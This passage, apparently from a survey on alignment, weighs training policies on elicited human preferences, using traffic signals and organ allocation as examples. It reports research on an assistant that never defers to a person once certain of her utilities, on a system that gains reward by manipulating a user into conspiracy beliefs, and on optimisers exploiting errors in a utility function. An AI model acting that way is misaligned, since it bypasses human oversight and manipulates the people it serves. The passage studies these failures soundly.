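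The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, relied on these values for many years, so they have influenced far more decisions than all the other studies in this section combined. However, they are population averages rather than any individual patient's utility function.

The time trade-off has its own bias. People who care less about the distant future give up their last few years of life more readily, so their answers give the state of health a lower value than their view of the illness would justify. The values also depend on who answers. Patients with a condition often give it a higher value than healthy people who only imagine it, so a treatment that relieves it can look less valuable when patients supply the numbers.

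## Should policies be trained on elicited preferences at all?

A health agency that refused to put a number on a year of severe pain would still have to decide which drugs to buy, and its purchases would still favour some patients over others. The case for training policies on elicited utilities starts from this point:

1. Every policy settles trade-offs between objectives, whether or not anyone meant it to.
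2. When people set the weights by hand, the trade-offs are hard to see and hard to get right.
3. Elicitation makes the trade-offs explicit, lets researchers test them against fresh answers, and can fit them to one person.
4. Once the utility function is explicit, a computer can search for policies that nobody would have designed.

If all this is true, someone balancing several objectives should elicit a utility function and train a policy on it instead of guessing the weights or writing the policy by hand.

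The first premise is hard to deny. An engineer who installs setting A instead of B without thinking about weights has still acted like someone who puts a weight below 0.6 on cars. The exception is choosing a setting that is worse than another on every objective, which is a mistake. The second premise is only partly true. OPTN published the weights in its lung score, but a reader who learns that waiting-list survival counts for 25 points still can't tell how many deaths that weight leads to.

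The third premise's claim about testing holds up well, since Zilberstein and colleagues checked each respondent's fitted weights against ten new answers, and a committee's guess can't be checked this way. The claim that elicitation is personal is weaker, because a junction or an organ system serves many people and someone has to combine their weights. The fourth premise is well supported but carries the most risk, because a computer that searches for high utility also tends to find errors in the utility function.

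So far we have only compared elicited weights with guessed ones. We have assumed that a person's preferences fit into one utility function and that we should train policies to satisfy them.

### Options that cannot be compared

Suppose the engineer has two utilities, one for cars and one for trams, and no fixed rate of exchange between them. Setting A is 10 seconds worse than B for cars and 15 seconds better for trams. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a person who has to choose between such settings improvises a weighting of cars against trams, which varies from one occasion to the next.

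Suppose the engineer's weight on cars averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The engineer picks A over B whenever the weight is below 0.6, which happens about 84% of the time. Another setting is 2.5 seconds better than B for both cars and trams. At equal weights, its advantage over B is 2.5 units, the same as A's, but the engineer picks it every time because it is better than B at any weight. The usual noise model assumes the same size of error for every pair, so it can't reproduce both results. It also treats the 16% of choices that went to B as mistakes, although the engineer made none.

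Benavoli and colleagues think forced answers are dangerous when an AI assistant learns from them. In their model, the assistant can carry out its plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then accepts or rejects the plan. If the assistant is certain of the person's utilities and believes that she sometimes errs, deferring only adds a risk of error, so it never defers. Forced answers make a perfectly rational person look error-prone, so such an assistant would decide without her.

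Their remedy is to let her say she cannot compare two options, and to learn a *vector-valued utility*, a list of utilities instead of a single number. If she is rational, no other action then beats deferring on every utility in the list.

The alarming result depends on the assistant being certain about what the person wants. A Gaussian process always leaves some uncertainty, and in the same model an uncertain assistant may do best to defer even to someone who makes mistakes. The argument is therefore much stronger against false certainty than against single utility functions.

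Elicitation can also work without reducing a person's preferences to a single number. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two hidden utilities who could keep both options when neither was better on both utilities. A program that fitted two utilities to 100 choices among 60 options recovered the hidden ones, up to changes that wouldn't affect the person's choices.

A program can also check whether "I can't choose" means a tie by shortening the car delay under A by one second and asking again. An engineer who found A and B exactly equal should now prefer A, while one who couldn't compare them will probably still be unable to choose.

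But the junction can run only one signal plan at a time. With a list of utilities, the program can discard every setting that is worse than another on all of them, and then someone has to choose among the rest. That choice involves the same trade-off, though the engineer can at least see it.

How often this happens depends on the decision. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sharply criticizes the whole approach but accepts that a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. Its example of a hard choice is whether to stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. Signal timing looks more like planning a trip, and allocating hearts is probably somewhere in between.

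### Is a weighted sum too crude?

Even people who can compare two patients may not do it by adding up weights. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Each participant explained three choices about which of two patients should get a kidney.

Ten of them used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Some only considered whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. One said losing a parent is so terrible for a child that a second child hardly changes the comparison. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some ignored small differences, and two cared about a patient's children only if the children, or the patient, were young.

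A weighted sum can't represent such rules. Suppose someone considers the first dependent worth five extra years of life and the second worth nothing. The sum has to give both dependents the same value, and a value of 2.5 years each would be wrong for both.

Many participants nevertheless said that assigning weights was the closest description of what they had done. When the interviewers asked for the weights, these participants could say which facts mattered more but not by how much. This supports the second premise, since people who reason with weights still can't state them.

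The best defence of the weighted sum is how well it predicts. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn the rules people described. It first gives each fact about a patient its own curve, which may jump at a threshold or depend on another fact, and then adds up the results. They fitted this model and several others to the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected, and to those of five simulated people who followed rules from the interviews. These are the shares of new choices that each model predicted correctly:

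| Model | First kidney study | Second kidney study | Simulated rule-followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Curve for each fact, then a sum | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the weighted sum was at most one point behind. There may have been little left to gain, since people change some of their answers. A weighted sum can also approximate a threshold rule quite well when few pairs depend on the threshold.

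High accuracy on ordinary pairs is less reassuring when the learned utility function is used to train a policy. If the weighted sum gives too much weight to the second, third and fourth dependents, the policy will favour patients with large families, and the error will affect every decision in which family size matters.

Cousins and colleagues add that accuracy isn't enough in moral decisions, because there is no correct answer to check against and people expect to see the reasons. For one participant, their model showed that extra years of life mattered only when the patient had no dependents. The weighted sum did not capture this, although its accuracy was nearly the same (76%, compared with 78% for their model).

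The richer model still gives each patient a score, so it is also a utility function. Thresholds and conditions are therefore a reason to replace the weighted sum, but they don't refute the rest of the argument for elicitation.

A habit of ignoring small differences is harder to accommodate, because it depends on both patients being compared and can lead to cyclic choices, like those of the engineer who distrusted the simulator. It's doubtful whether a policy should copy this habit, since people may ignore small differences to save effort, and a computer doesn't need to save that effort.

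### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that a record of people's choices leaves out the reasons for their preferences. A program that learns only the choices can't determine which of them the person would stand by in a new situation. Treating preferences as values is widespread. In 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied on preferences instead.

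Preferences can be a poor guide to what is good for people. Passengers who know nothing about a planned tram line can't give it the right weight. Passengers who have put up with slow trams for years may have stopped minding. If so, a program trained on their answers will give delays little weight and keep the trams slow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace this second problem to Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who pointed out that people adapt their preferences to what is available.

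A program could aim for *informed preferences*, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution. It deals with ignorance, but not with a person whose values really change, since neither the old nor the new values may be better informed than the other.

The problem gets worse when the system can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first step at −100, but once he believes the theories, he would rate each further step at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them breaks even after two steps and gains from then on, so it converts Bob against his present wishes.

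Judging every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. Most of the applications in the previous section also rely on initial preferences, because researchers asked their questions once and then treated the answers as fixed. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each one either gave the system an incentive to influence people in undesirable ways or made it so cautious that it would do nothing in many situations.

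Later work has not fully answered these critics. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues but set aside the philosophical question. They keep preferences as the target and drop some assumptions about them, such as completeness.

Even critics such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for systems with a narrow job. They object mainly to using preferences as the target for assistants that help someone with everything over a long period. A signal plan is unlikely to change what the engineer values, and the city can repeat the questions every few years. If the answers change, the city has to decide which to follow. Keswani and colleagues, who studied repeated kidney choices, say this depends on whether the change is arbitrary or reflects new values.

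When developers ask someone which of two responses is more helpful, that person judges the responses against a standard and may not personally want either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF in practice aligns models with standards for a particular role, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes the same view. The Amsterdam experts were presumably judging what was good for the city, and the participants in the intensive-care study imagined they were writing a hospital's guidelines.

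If this is right, elicitation is still useful for finding out how people apply a standard, but the question has to specify the standard. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and might answer differently if asked whether developers should offer one. People who are asked only "Which do you prefer?" have to guess which question is meant.

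### Should people judge cases or results?

Suppose a hospital has one donor heart today and two patients. The first would gain two years of life from it but will die within the month without it. The second would gain ten years from a transplant today or nine from one next month. If another heart is sure to arrive next month, the first patient should get today's heart, because both then survive and gain 11 years between them. If no other heart is coming, many people would choose the second patient.

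Someone choosing between two patients, with no other information, has to guess how many donor hearts will become available, so the choice reflects that guess as well as the person's values. Zilberstein and colleagues say this confuses means with ends, a distinction John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm drew for kidney exchange in 2015. In their view, people should say what the whole system should achieve, and a computer should work out which patient goes first.

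A utility function over results also gives the computer something to maximise, which a set of choices between patients does not. It can remain valid when medical practice or the supply of hearts changes, whereas a score for ranking patients might need new weights.

But people may care about the rule as well as its results. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed wanted to give lower priority to patients who had committed crimes or damaged their own health, while others thought it unfair to penalize anyone for their past. Several thought that, in fairness, whoever had waited longest should go first. Two policies could have the same survival and transplant rates but differ in all these respects, and a survey about those rates would not distinguish between them.

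Some values about the rule can become limits on the policy. Nearly all the interviewees ruled out race, gender and religion, and a developer can withhold such facts from the policy without giving them a weight, though a neural network may still infer them from other facts, such as an address. Other values can become objectives, as in the heart survey, which included the transplant rate for patients from poor communities. A belief that people should wait their turn is harder to convert, but the developer could add an objective for how often the policy passes over someone who has waited longer.

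People may also be bad at judging large numbers. In a survey that William Desvousges and colleagues published in 1993, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88.

Each of those groups saw only one number, whereas the heart survey showed two options side by side, which makes differences easier to notice. In one question, option B led to 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year than option A but 95 fewer transplants. The screen showed percentages, numbers of people and the difference between the options. A linear utility predicted about four in five of the respondents' clear preferences, so they reacted to the figures in a fairly regular way. The study didn't test whether they gave 600 deaths twice the weight of 300.

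The researchers need both kinds of question. Questions about results are better for setting weights, because they don't require people to guess how an entire transplant system works. After training the policy, the researchers could show respondents some of the choices it would make between patients. If a respondent objects, the survey may have left out something that matters to them, or they may not have realised what their own priorities require.

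### Alternatives to elicited utilities

Letting experts set the weights is inexpensive, and experts know things that survey respondents don't, such as the logistical problems that led officials to change the lung score. Committee members are also accountable in a way that an average of anonymous answers isn't, because patients can question them and a government can replace them. But the weights often determine how many years of life to give up for fairness, and experts have no special authority on that question.

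Written principles suit systems whose objectives nobody can list in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI assistant should follow a standard for good assistants, which the people affected would negotiate. The standard might require the assistant to admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave truly hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also bases its principles on agreement between the people affected, and recommends approximating that agreement when there is too little time or computing power to work it out.

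A patient can dispute a principle more easily than a weight of 0.28. But principles rarely specify how much of one good to give up for another, and strict priorities can have absurd results. Benavoli and colleagues, who favour strict priorities for shutdown commands, admit that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive to get coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

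*Deliberation*, in which people discuss their reasons before they decide, can change their answers. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about whether a fact about a patient was relevant, two of them about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A quick survey would have recorded only their first opinion. However, the researchers did not check whether the new opinions lasted, and in a group discussion the most persuasive speaker may have too much influence. People who have talked through the issues still need some way to set the weights, so deliberation works better as preparation for elicitation than as a replacement.

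The last alternative is to show people a finished policy and ask whether they accept it. They can then object to an effect that nobody had thought to list as an objective, or notice that the policy exploits an error in the utility function. Judging a finished policy is also easier than judging invented profiles. But a rejection gives little guidance on how to improve the policy, and approval doesn't rule out a better one. Complicated policies also take time to understand.

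A transplant system could combine these methods. Written principles could specify which facts the policy must never use. Patients and doctors could discuss the objectives and then make the comparisons that set the weights. After training, they could review the policy's results and a sample of its decisions, with the power to reject the policy. Most of the people in the kidney interviews would probably want this review, since 17 of the 20 called for caution and substantial human oversight.
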